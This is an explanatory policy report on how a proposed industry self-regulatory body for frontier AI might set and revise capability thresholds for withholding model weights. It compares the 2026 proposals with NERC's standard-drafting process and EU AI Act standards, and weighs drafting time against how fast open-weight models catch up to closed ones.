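# How an AI industry body would set and revise capability thresholds for withholding model weights

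## What the proposed industry bodies are and what they would decide

A self-regulatory organization for frontier AI is a proposed private body that would write binding safety rules for the companies building the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The companies would pay for it, and a US government agency would supervise it. Several versions were proposed between April and August 2026, most copied from the bodies that oversee stockbrokers and the power grid. None existed by December. Such a body could set the level of ability above which a developer must not publish a model's weights.

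### Open weights and capability thresholds

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access to the model as a hosted service. Or it can publish them for anyone to download, run and modify, in which case the model has open weights. Researchers and small companies value open weights because they can study a model closely, adapt it, and use it without sending their data to anyone. But users can also remove the safeguards with a little further training, so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot cut off their access.

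A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a story by Bloomberg reporters. Anthropic objected to the order but could comply because it controlled access to the models. Had it published the weights, every copy already downloaded would have kept working. A rule about weights therefore has to take effect before publication, on whatever evidence exists at that moment. A developer that withholds weights too cautiously can still publish them later, but it cannot undo publishing them too early.

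A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as expert-level help in making a pathogen, at which a rule begins to apply. Here the rule is a duty to withhold weights. Developers already set their own thresholds. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that every major laboratory publishes a safety framework naming the capabilities that would stop a launch. He also reports that in April Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of defensive cybersecurity partners. It widened access in July, after the federal government agreed.

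Voluntary restraint of this kind tends to erode. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026) describes how Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and how OpenAI shortened its testing before deployment. He treats this as a collective action problem, because a company that spends longer on safety releases later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to agree to slow down.

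The problem is worse for open weights, because a single publisher is enough to make an ability widely available. Suppose five developers withhold models of a certain ability and a sixth publishes a comparable one two months later. The five have delayed public access to that ability by two months. That might be long enough to patch some vulnerable software, but it is much less protection than each of the five would have hoped for from its own policy.

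### The supervised self-regulatory organization

The proposed remedy is a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), which would bind all the developers at once. Any firm that wants to work in the field must join. Members' fees fund the SRO, and its rules carry the force of law. A government agency supervises the SRO and can direct it or veto its actions. This supervision is both a safeguard and a constitutional requirement, because under the private nondelegation doctrine a private group's rules cannot bind anyone until the government approves them.

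Three existing organizations recur in the debate:

- The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms, on a budget of $1.3 billion that comes from industry fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.
- The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States and can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter.
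- The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is not an SRO: it accredits the organizations that develop US standards and sets the procedural rules they follow. Work on a consensus framework for frontier AI risk has already begun under an ANSI-accredited committee, as ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced in June.

An AI body would be much smaller, with perhaps a dozen members, and Thomas expects each to have far more political and cultural weight than a typical brokerage. That would make the members easier to watch, but a handful of firms could also dominate the writing of a rule on what their competitors may publish.

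### The proposals of 2026

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, made the first of these proposals on 29 April. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and require every AI company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join an SRO. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which every major US developer except xAI then belonged, would take on that role. His article contains the most concrete threshold in any of the proposals, though only as a hypothetical. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run a specified battery of further tests before deployment. If the results were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or abandon the release. The SRO could fine a developer that skipped this process and suspend its model, but suspension, though a real threat for a hosted model, would have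 little effect once the weights were published.

Google adopted the structure in June and named it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would make every company that has developed a frontier model a member. Google would at first identify frontier models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, setting the figure at 10^26 floating point operations (FLOPs), or a hundred trillion trillion. It calls this figure a placeholder and concedes that the measure is poor, too broad for some models and too narrow for others. Either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would "promptly" replace it with a standard based on capability. That standard would depend on whether a model can meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks or give expert-level help in creating chemical, biological, radiological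 or nuclear tools. Google does not define "meaningfully" or say which of the two organizations would.

Under Google's plan, each developer would publish its own framework, with its own risk tiers and matching safeguards, until common benchmarks exist. Auditors would check once a year that the developer had followed its framework, and the developer would attest to the FARO that it had done so before releasing a materially new model. In this interim period, the FARO would enforce thresholds its members had written for themselves. A company could pass its audit even if its framework permitted open weights at a level where a rival's did not. In these requirements, Google discusses securing weights against theft or tampering before release, but not a developer's decision to publish them.

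Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published under his own name on 14 July. His Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks, and a model that met certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, passing it would become a condition of deployment in the US market. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and signs of deception, among other things. The body would update them "perhaps quarterly to start" and drop any that had become too easy. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

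Hassabis is also the clearest of the company authors on open weights. He says the framework could apply to any Frontier-class model, open or closed, whatever its country of origin. Reviewing models before release suits open weights, since that is the last point at which a rule can work. Developers would also work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release, but this is poorly suited to open weights because the publisher can offer a corrected version but cannot withdraw the faulty one. Hassabis does not explain what failing the assessment would mean in practice. A single pass mark for "deployment" could not account for a model that is safe enough to offer through a monitored service but too dangerous to release as a file.

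Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan inside the administration and that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. According to Claims Journal, the plan would create a regulator like FINRA that would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would both help set the safety standards. Gadinis, writing in September, says the regulator would report to a Treasury official instead. It remained unclear what kinds of tests the plan would involve, where the funds would come from, what role the SEC would play and what any threshold would be.

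In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published on 30 July, Thomas (2026) keeps the 10^26 figure as the test for membership but would have the supervisor update it and eventually replace it with a test of capability. He argues that incumbents would set the threshold to suit themselves, because membership determines who bears the costs and who votes.

Thomas also has the supervisor, rather than the SRO, set the rules for open-weight models. Foreign developers who publish weights have no incentive to obey an American body, so he puts the burden on the US companies that deploy their models. The supervisor would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded safety tests. Companies could deploy only registered models, and would have to attest that they had not fine-tuned them to weaken safeguards or increase dangerous capabilities. These rules control the use of models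 more than their publication. Thomas acknowledges that regulation of foreign models will reach businesses better than individuals, but argues that businesses account for most of the volume and much of the risk. That may be true of risk in general, but the registry would not reach a lone attacker who downloads a model.

The last step was a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that officials had circulated the draft internally over the summer but that the effort had stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays the explanation that the order failed to win enough support within the administration.

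### The case for a government body instead

OpenAI began from a different position, arguing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. The paper proposes building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, and eventually requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release, and if it missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

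The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, which would put some pressure on a company that wants to keep selling a hosted service. For open weights, that pressure would come too late, because a developer could publish a worrying evaluation and the weights on the same day. OpenAI's plan uses capability thresholds to decide which developers need periodic outside assessments and when a new version of a model must be evaluated again, but none of these thresholds requires a developer to withhold anything.

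Anthropic favoured a direct regulator. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an essay about a month before Hassabis's that the government could supervise AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation, SiliconANGLE reported. On that model public officials, and not an industry board, would set the line. The difference from Hassabis is narrower than the labels suggest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outside testing before release and a body able to set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it deemed too dangerous. (That last power is hard to square with OpenAI's own blueprint.)

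Others distrust industry self-regulation. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a government regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice and independent research. The regulator could not lower a standard once it was set. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) allows self-regulatory organizations (SROs) a narrow role but argues from the record of financial regulation that they cannot replace public oversight.

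### Where matters stand in December 2026

President Trump made a new agency look unlikely on 14 September, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, took the post as a fair warning about any federal AI regulator. He argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, the president can dismiss the head of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. The same objection applies to the Treasury plan and to two other ideas he lists: Senator John Thune's proposed office with power to block a model's release, and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed pause until a new cabinet agency exists. Thomas draws the opposite lesson from the ruling, arguing that if no agency is independent any more, an SRO's board is the best remaining place for independence because the president cannot remove its members.

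The companies meanwhile went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on FINRA (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By late September the three had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan adds that it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that its enforcement powers are still undefined. Without a supervisor or compulsory membership, it is not an SRO in Thomas and Google's sense. It could announce a threshold for withholding weights, but a developer that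 wanted to publish its weights could decline to join.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described a committee of about ten people to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House announced no means of enforcement, that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The accord covers how companies monitor and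 audit themselves, but it sets no capability threshold at which they must withhold a model.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, though it would still need Trump's signature. Thomas considers a statute essential to compel membership in an SRO, create an antitrust exception and make the rules binding. In his view, the president acting alone could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act and favour compliant companies in federal purchasing.

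The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which like other stock exchanges is an SRO, filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC on 1 December. The standards would require annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). If they work as listing rules, a company that dislikes them can list on another exchange, an option that brokerage firms under FINRA do not have.

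### The missing drafting procedure

Most of the discussion of thresholds in these proposals concerns who or what the new body would cover, including the 10^26 figure, the definition of "Frontier-class", and the choice between measuring companies and measuring models. A threshold for withholding weights would instead determine when a company already covered may not release a model's weights. Only Thomas's biological example is close to such a threshold, and he offers it to illustrate enforcement, not as a draft.

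The proposals give little detail on how an industry body would write such a rule. Google would have the FARO keep "a repository of standards and benchmarks" with federal experts. Hassabis would have the Standards Body develop its tests in consultation with the companies at first, and later write tests that the companies have not seen. Thomas gives the most detail. Technical staff would draft rules, a board would approve them, and the supervisor would make the final decision. None of the three explains who would propose a cut-off score, what evidence would have to accompany it, or how a company or university that depends on open weights could object and get an answer.

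Science alone will not determine where to set the threshold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by former government AI officials and policy specialists, warns that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top and can no longer be told apart. Results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and a certificate issued one day is weak evidence about a system that changes the next. Somebody will have to choose a level while experts disagree, and the choice will affect companies' revenue. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His suspicion has some basis here, because companies that sell hosted models would lose little from a ban on open weights and might face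 fewer free competitors. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* goes further and proposes keeping AI company money out of the process that defines "safe" and "tested", which is hard to reconcile with a body that the industry funds.

The proposals contain only slightly more detail on revision. Thomas's April plan lets minor changes, including updates to testing benchmarks, take effect immediately, while full rules go through months of review and public comment. But replacing a test with a harder or easier one can change which developers must withhold their weights, just as rewriting the rule can, and he does not explain whether such a replacement would count as a minor change.

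## How a consensus standard is written, and how long it takes

The AI proposals leave out a drafting procedure, but NERC has a written one for the standards that bind North America's power companies. Its manual specifies who may propose a standard, how long the public has to comment and how large a majority a draft needs. NERC has also had to report to FERC, its supervisor, on how long the process takes. NERC expects to replace the procedure in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it worked as follows.

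### From a request to a binding rule

Anyone, including a utility, a state official or a private citizen, can start the process by filling in a Standard Authorization Request, which describes the problem and the scope of the proposed work. A request for a new standard should include a technical justification covering benefits, costs, the engineering basis and any alternatives considered, according to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper from the task force redesigning the process. The Standards Committee, which the industry's segments elect, can accept the request, send it back for more work, reject it for good cause, or wait for a better justification.

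If the committee accepts the request, NERC posts it for 30 days of public comment. No draft exists yet, so people comment on whether the grid needs a standard and what it should cover. The committee appoints a drafting team, usually after a public call for nominations. The team works through the comments, revises the request, posts it again if necessary, and asks the committee for permission to start drafting.

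The team then writes the requirements, the measures for judging compliance, a technical rationale, and an implementation plan that sets when each requirement takes effect. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) requires NERC to post this package for at least 45 calendar days. During the first 30 days, companies and others on NERC's register of voters can join the pool that will vote on the standard. The pool votes in the last 10 days, and the draft needs two-thirds of the vote, weighted by industry segment, to pass.

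Most first drafts fail. The team then answers the comments, revises the text and posts it again, this time for as little as 30 days, with another ballot at the end, and repeats this until a draft passes. A 10-day final ballot follows, in which voters can change their earlier votes but the team can no longer change the substance. Since 2023 the team has been able to skip the final ballot if the previous one reached 85% and the text has not changed. NERC's board then adopts the standard and files it with FERC, and no US company has to comply until FERC approves it. The duties may begin years after that, because companies need time to buy equipment or train staff.

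An AI body would use the request to decide whether it needs a threshold for, say, help in making pathogens. Serious argument over the cut-off score would begin only with the first draft, several months into the process.

### Where the time goes

The fixed periods for a standard that passes on its third ballot total 145 days, or under five months: 30 days for comment on the request, 45 for the first draft, 30 for each of the next two drafts and 10 for the final ballot. Most projects take far longer, with the extra time falling between postings.

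NERC's 2023 revision of its own rulebook, which was meant to make NERC faster, is a well-documented example of a quick passage. NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) gives the dates. The board asked for the changes in February 2022. The first draft was open from 18 January to 6 March 2023 and won 37.7% of the vote. The second, open from 13 April to 30 May, won 97.49%, and the final ballot closed on 15 June with 96.83%. The board approved the changes in August, NERC filed them on 15 September and FERC approved them on 28 November. Voting took five months and the approvals more than five, but the whole effort took 21 months, counting the eleven between the board's request and the first draft.

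Scoping is slow in ordinary projects too. NERC (2022) found that the average time from the Standards Committee's first look at a request to its permission to start drafting rose from about four months for projects begun in 2016 to about nine months for those begun in 2019. NERC's staff thought people were using this phase to argue about solutions when they should have been establishing the problem. A narrowly worded request could then rule out a compromise that emerged later, and the team would have to post the request again.

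In 2023, NERC clarified its rule on comment periods to speed this phase up, but the committee then chose the slower type more often. Requests that have already had some expert vetting qualify for an "informal" comment period, in which the team can reply to all the comments with one summary. A formal period requires a written answer to each comment, which can add up to three weeks. Before the change, the committee chose a formal period for 3 of the 16 requests recommended for an informal one. Afterward, it did so for 5 of 6. NERC could not identify a specific reason for the increase.

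NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) reports that 82% of first ballots, 64% of second ballots and 59% of third ballots failed in 2026, up to August. Before December 2022, 46% of third ballots failed. At the 2026 rates, a draft standard would have about a 31% chance of still lacking approval after three ballots. NERC's documents differ on the usual number of rounds. The 2025 filing gives an average of three, while the 2026 plan says completed projects averaged two and active ones are heading for at least three.

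Each failure adds more than another 30 days of posting, since the team also has to read the comments, answer them and agree on new wording. NERC's task force described the cycle as "Lather, Rinse, Repeat". It also noticed that companies read every phrase with a future audit in mind, so drafts repeatedly fail over compliance worries. AI developers would presumably read a phrase like Google's "meaningfully facilitate" the same way, and with better reason, since the phrase could decide whether they may publish a product.

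Standards are drafted by volunteers with other jobs. NERC estimates that nine projects it hopes to finish before the new procedure starts will take drafting-team members 20,630 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's full-time work. One of these projects, on the risks of using outside cloud services, accounts for 7,080 of those hours, divided among about ten experts. It dates from 2023, and NERC expected the drafting to last until December 2026. Each voting organization also spends about 10 hours per ballot. When a team member resigns, finding a replacement through public nomination takes at least two or three months. An AI body would probably have more trouble finding drafters, because few people can design a credible test of dangerous biological ability and many of them work for the companies that the threshold would bind.

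Most of the delay falls between postings, so shortening the comment periods helps only a little. When NERC cut the minimum for later rounds from 45 days to 30, it saved 45 days across all its projects, or 5.5% of the time spent in those rounds. The saving was small partly because the committee had already waived the rules to meet FERC's deadlines, which made 18 of the 27 later rounds in the study shorter than the new minimum.

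Project lengths vary widely. After an earlier streamlining in 2013, some projects finished in less than a year. The projects NERC lists as notably slow include standards on single points of failure (2015 to 2018), system operating limits (2015 to 2021), and communication between grid operators (2007 to 2014). NERC usually measures a project's length only to the last day of the final ballot, so adoption by the board and review by FERC take additional time.

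The scope document for NERC's task force gives 12 months from identifying a risk as an example of a goal. If scoping takes nine months, the average for projects begun in 2019, and the draft needs three ballots and a final one, scoping and the posting periods alone would take almost 13 months. Writing the standard, answering comments and getting FERC's approval would add to that. To meet the goal, NERC would have to scope projects much faster and win approval in fewer rounds.

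### The cold-weather standard

In February 2021 a winter storm knocked out power plants in Texas and neighbouring states. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to a FERC order. Severe cold had already strained the grid in 2011, 2014 and 2018. Someone had requested a cold-weather standard after the 2011 event, but a decade later none was in force.

NERC already had a project under way when the storm hit. It had opened in 2019 and met so much resistance that scoping took about a year. Drafting then took only about eight months, which is why NERC counts the project among its successes. FERC approved the resulting standards in August 2021, six months after the storm. If the project had started in February 2021 and moved at the same pace, the final ballot would have come in the autumn of 2022.

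A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC reported in November 2021 and recommended further changes. NERC then opened another project, which produced EOP-012, a standard on preparing generators for extreme cold. NERC filed the first version in October 2022, and FERC approved it in February 2023 but ordered improvements within a year. MRO (2023), the grid's regional reliability body for the Midwest, reported that, to meet this deadline, the Standards Committee let the drafting team cut later comment periods from 45 days to as few as 20 and the final ballot from 10 days to five. NERC filed the second version on 16 February 2024. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024), dated 27 June, approved that version and again required changes.

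According to NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2024-03 Revisions to EOP-012-2* (2025), FERC allowed nine months this time. Voters rejected two drafts, Utility Dive reported. The second won 44.54% when it needed 67%, which NERC described as a 2% improvement on the previous ballot. With the deadline of 27 March 2025 approaching, the board used a special power to finish the standard without the voters' consent. The text still had a 45-day public comment period, which closed in March. NERC filed it in the spring, and FERC approved this third version of the standard in September 2025, four years and seven months after the storm.

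FERC accepted imperfect versions in 2021, 2023 and 2024 and told NERC to improve them, so the grid had some rules in force while the work continued. The ballots are hard to interpret because generator owners have to pay for winter protection but also know which measures work on their equipment. We can't tell from a vote of 44.54% how many of the objections were about cost and how many were about engineering. Ballots on an AI threshold would have the same ambiguity, especially if a developer that had built its business on open weights kept voting no.

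### ANSI's requirements

NERC did not invent most of these steps. Its process follows ANSI's Essential Requirements, and until 2023 NERC's own rules obliged it to keep its ANSI accreditation. NERC reproduces the ten requirements as they stood in March 2022. Some are housekeeping, such as having written procedures and avoiding conflicts with existing standards. One requires a balance of interests among the participants. The others that matter most here are these:

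- **Openness.** Anyone with a direct and material interest can take part, without undue financial barriers. The developer must announce the work early enough for people to join, and it cannot make the right to vote conditional on belonging to an organization.
- **Answers to objections.** The developer must give prompt consideration to written views and objections from all participants. NERC's version obliges drafting teams to try to resolve each objection that concerns the topic under review.
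- **Consensus.** The developer must document evidence of consensus through a vote. Unanimity is not necessary.
- **Appeals.** There must be a realistic, impartial way to appeal against any action or failure to act. These appeals concern procedure, including whether a technical issue received due process.

Under the detailed policies that accompany its ten requirements, ANSI generally expects a developer to revise, reaffirm or withdraw a standard within five years. NERC's rules provide for a review after ten years, and NERC has postponed the reviews coming due until its new procedure is running. Either interval would be far too long for an AI threshold.

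These rules would give outsiders a real but limited role in setting a weights threshold. A university that depends on open models could object that a proposed cut-off score would block the release of harmless models. The drafters would have to consider the objection, and if they ignored it, the university could appeal. But it could not win the appeal merely by showing that the score was wrong. The openness rule would also be a problem for several of the 2026 proposals, because an SRO that let only its member companies vote on standards could not meet it.

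NERC dropped the accreditation requirement in November 2023. It had never submitted a standard to ANSI for approval, since its standards go to FERC and the Canadian authorities. ANSI also wrote its rules for voluntary standards, and NERC sometimes has to depart from those rules. It shortens comment periods to meet a regulator's deadline, and it has a confidential procedure for national security emergencies. An AI body would need a similar procedure, because publishing a full test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could give an attacker useful information.

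Dropping ANSI accreditation saved NERC very little time. NERC found that accreditation had taken 8 to 10 working days every five years and about one day a year, and that staff did this work in parallel with the drafting. The slow parts of an ANSI process are the comment periods, the written answers and the repeated votes, and NERC kept nearly all of them. It still posts first drafts for 45 days and ballots by segment. In 2006, FERC had accepted ANSI accreditation as one reasonable way to ensure openness but worried about how long standards would take. An AI body that avoided ANSI to move faster would save almost no time unless it also gave up some of those steps.

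### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union has already written AI rules that depend on standards that did not yet exist. Its AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but the law presumes that a company that does so meets the matching requirement.

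In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due by the end of April 2025, but the organizations missed that deadline. By October 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026 and had agreed to let some drafts skip the last formal vote if those drafts did well in the public consultation.

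Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, citing the missing standards as one reason. The amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. It postponed some of them to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties had been in the Act since 2024, but legislators were unwilling to let them start without the detail the standards would supply.

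Some European politicians think the whole system is too slow. At a European Parliament committee meeting on 24 March 2026, speakers said a standard takes eight years on average. CEN and CENELEC replied that this figure did not represent most development cycles today, and that some improvements depended on the Commission and others as well as on them. If the AI standards arrive near the revised date, they will have taken much less than eight years, although they were still too late for the law that depended on them.

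A US body could easily repeat this mistake. If the duty to withhold weights began only when the body adopted a threshold, every failed ballot would extend the period in which anyone could publish any weights, and a company that preferred no threshold would benefit from each delay. Europe can at least apply its duties to many existing systems once the standards arrive, but a developer cannot recall weights it has already published.

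### What the slow steps are for

Several of the slow steps serve purposes that an AI body would have to meet some other way if it skipped them. The scoping phase warns companies that their obligations may change and shows whether others agree that there is a problem. The comment periods bring in people who know things the drafters don't. A power company can point out that a requirement would damage a particular type of turbine. An outside laboratory might show that a proposed AI test gives high scores to models that have merely memorized its answers, and it is much better to learn this before the test is used to decide what a company may publish.

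The written answers also save some time later. When NERC files a standard, FERC gets a record of who objected, what they said and how the drafters responded. NERC says that regulators tend to approve its standards faster than other types of regulation, and that few are challenged after filing. NERC has an interest in praising its own process, but the claim is plausible. A company barred from publishing a valuable model would very likely sue, and the supervisor would have a weak case unless it could show that someone had considered the company's evidence.

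Repeated ballots are the hardest part of the process to defend, though they do force the drafters to address objections from the people who will have to apply the standard. At NERC, support rose from 37.7% to 97.49% within three months, so a failed vote can lead to a text that nearly everyone accepts. In the cold-weather ballots, however, the second attempt barely changed the result. A third or fourth round is worth having only if people are still raising new problems, because once they are repeating earlier objections, the vote mostly measures who would rather not have the rule.

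Some of the delay is waste, as when a project waits months for a new team member or sits idle until the next committee meeting. Many of the power companies and others who answered the task force's 2025 survey wanted tighter schedules and fewer gaps between rounds, but many also wanted to keep open comment periods and the duty to answer comments. An AI body would have, if anything, a stronger reason to keep both. The universities and small companies that use open weights would mostly be outside the membership, and a comment that the drafters have to answer may be their only influence on a threshold.

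## How far capabilities move while a standard is being written

AI models change far more than a power grid does in 21 months, the time NERC needed to revise its own rulebook. An AI body that opened a project of that length in February 2025 would have finished in November 2026. Over that period, the top score on one widely used index rose from 143, for OpenAI's o1, to 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. For a rule about weights, it also matters how soon an open model reaches the level that a closed one has just passed.

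### The pace of the frontier

Both scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, finds that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The record among earlier, non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. At the current rate, the record rises by 3.5 points during a 3-month procedure, 14 during a 12-month one and 28 during a 24-month one. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 13 points higher than its o1-mini, released in September 2024.

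Fable 5.2 set the latest record about five months ahead of this trend. The trend line was at about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. The previous high was 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that the new record is one data point. Epoch had also just changed how it calculates scores, but the change moved recent models' scores by only about a point on average.

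A general capability index is an imperfect guide to what a model can do in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top the index. A threshold for withholding weights would depend on particular dangerous abilities, which can improve at a different rate from the index.

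Hacking ability is the best measured of these capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a 12-month procedure, task length would grow almost threefold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. A drafting team that planned around the November figure would have had to redo its schedule three months later.

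### How soon open models follow

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range covers two kinds of test. In one, a set of 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

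The upper figure comes from tests in which a model must attack a simulated company network without help. The main test has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI regards these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

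Epoch's cybersecurity index shows a similar result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the newer GLM-5.3 with closed frontier models. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

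The lag can be much shorter in general ability. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the release of its weights and the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score. Several leading open models were two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the evaluator METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also cites an average gap from Epoch of 8 index points, or "about four months", although 8 points would be nearly seven months at the current rate.

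Part of the spread arises because open models improve in jumps. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored 152 in June 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July, so K3 would have crossed a threshold of 153 and a threshold of 157 on the same day. A closed model had passed 153 in November 2025, eight months before K3's weights were due, but none passed 157 until March, less than five months before. K3's score also has a 90% range of 155 to 160, and the lag would be more than seven months at 155 and about three at 160. A body that doesn't know where in a jump its threshold will fall should plan for a lag at the short end of the spread.

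None of these figures covers biology, the subject of Thomas's example threshold, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. A body writing a biological threshold would have to measure that lag itself.

### The timing condition

Suppose an industry body starts work on the day the first closed model crosses a threshold, and its procedure takes 12 months. If open models cross the threshold 4 to 7 months after the closed model, the rule will come 5 to 8 months too late to cover the first of them. By then, the best open models could be 6 to 9 index points past the threshold if they improve as fast as closed ones.

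The general condition is simple. Let P be the length of the procedure, from the first request to the day the rule binds, including the supervisor's approval. Let L be the lag between the first closed model to cross the threshold and the first open one. Let W be the advance warning, meaning how long before the closed model crosses the body starts work. The rule is in force before the first open model crosses only if

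P < L + W

If the body gets no warning, its procedure has to take less time than the lag. The table uses AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag, and the third column is based on the assumption that the length of cyber tasks models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months.

| Length of procedure | Rise in the ECI | Growth in cyber task length | When the rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
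| 3 months | 3.5 points | 1.6 times | 1 to 4 months before the first open model |
| 12 months | 14 points | 6 times | 5 to 8 months after |
| 24 months | 28 points | 34 times | 17 to 20 months after |

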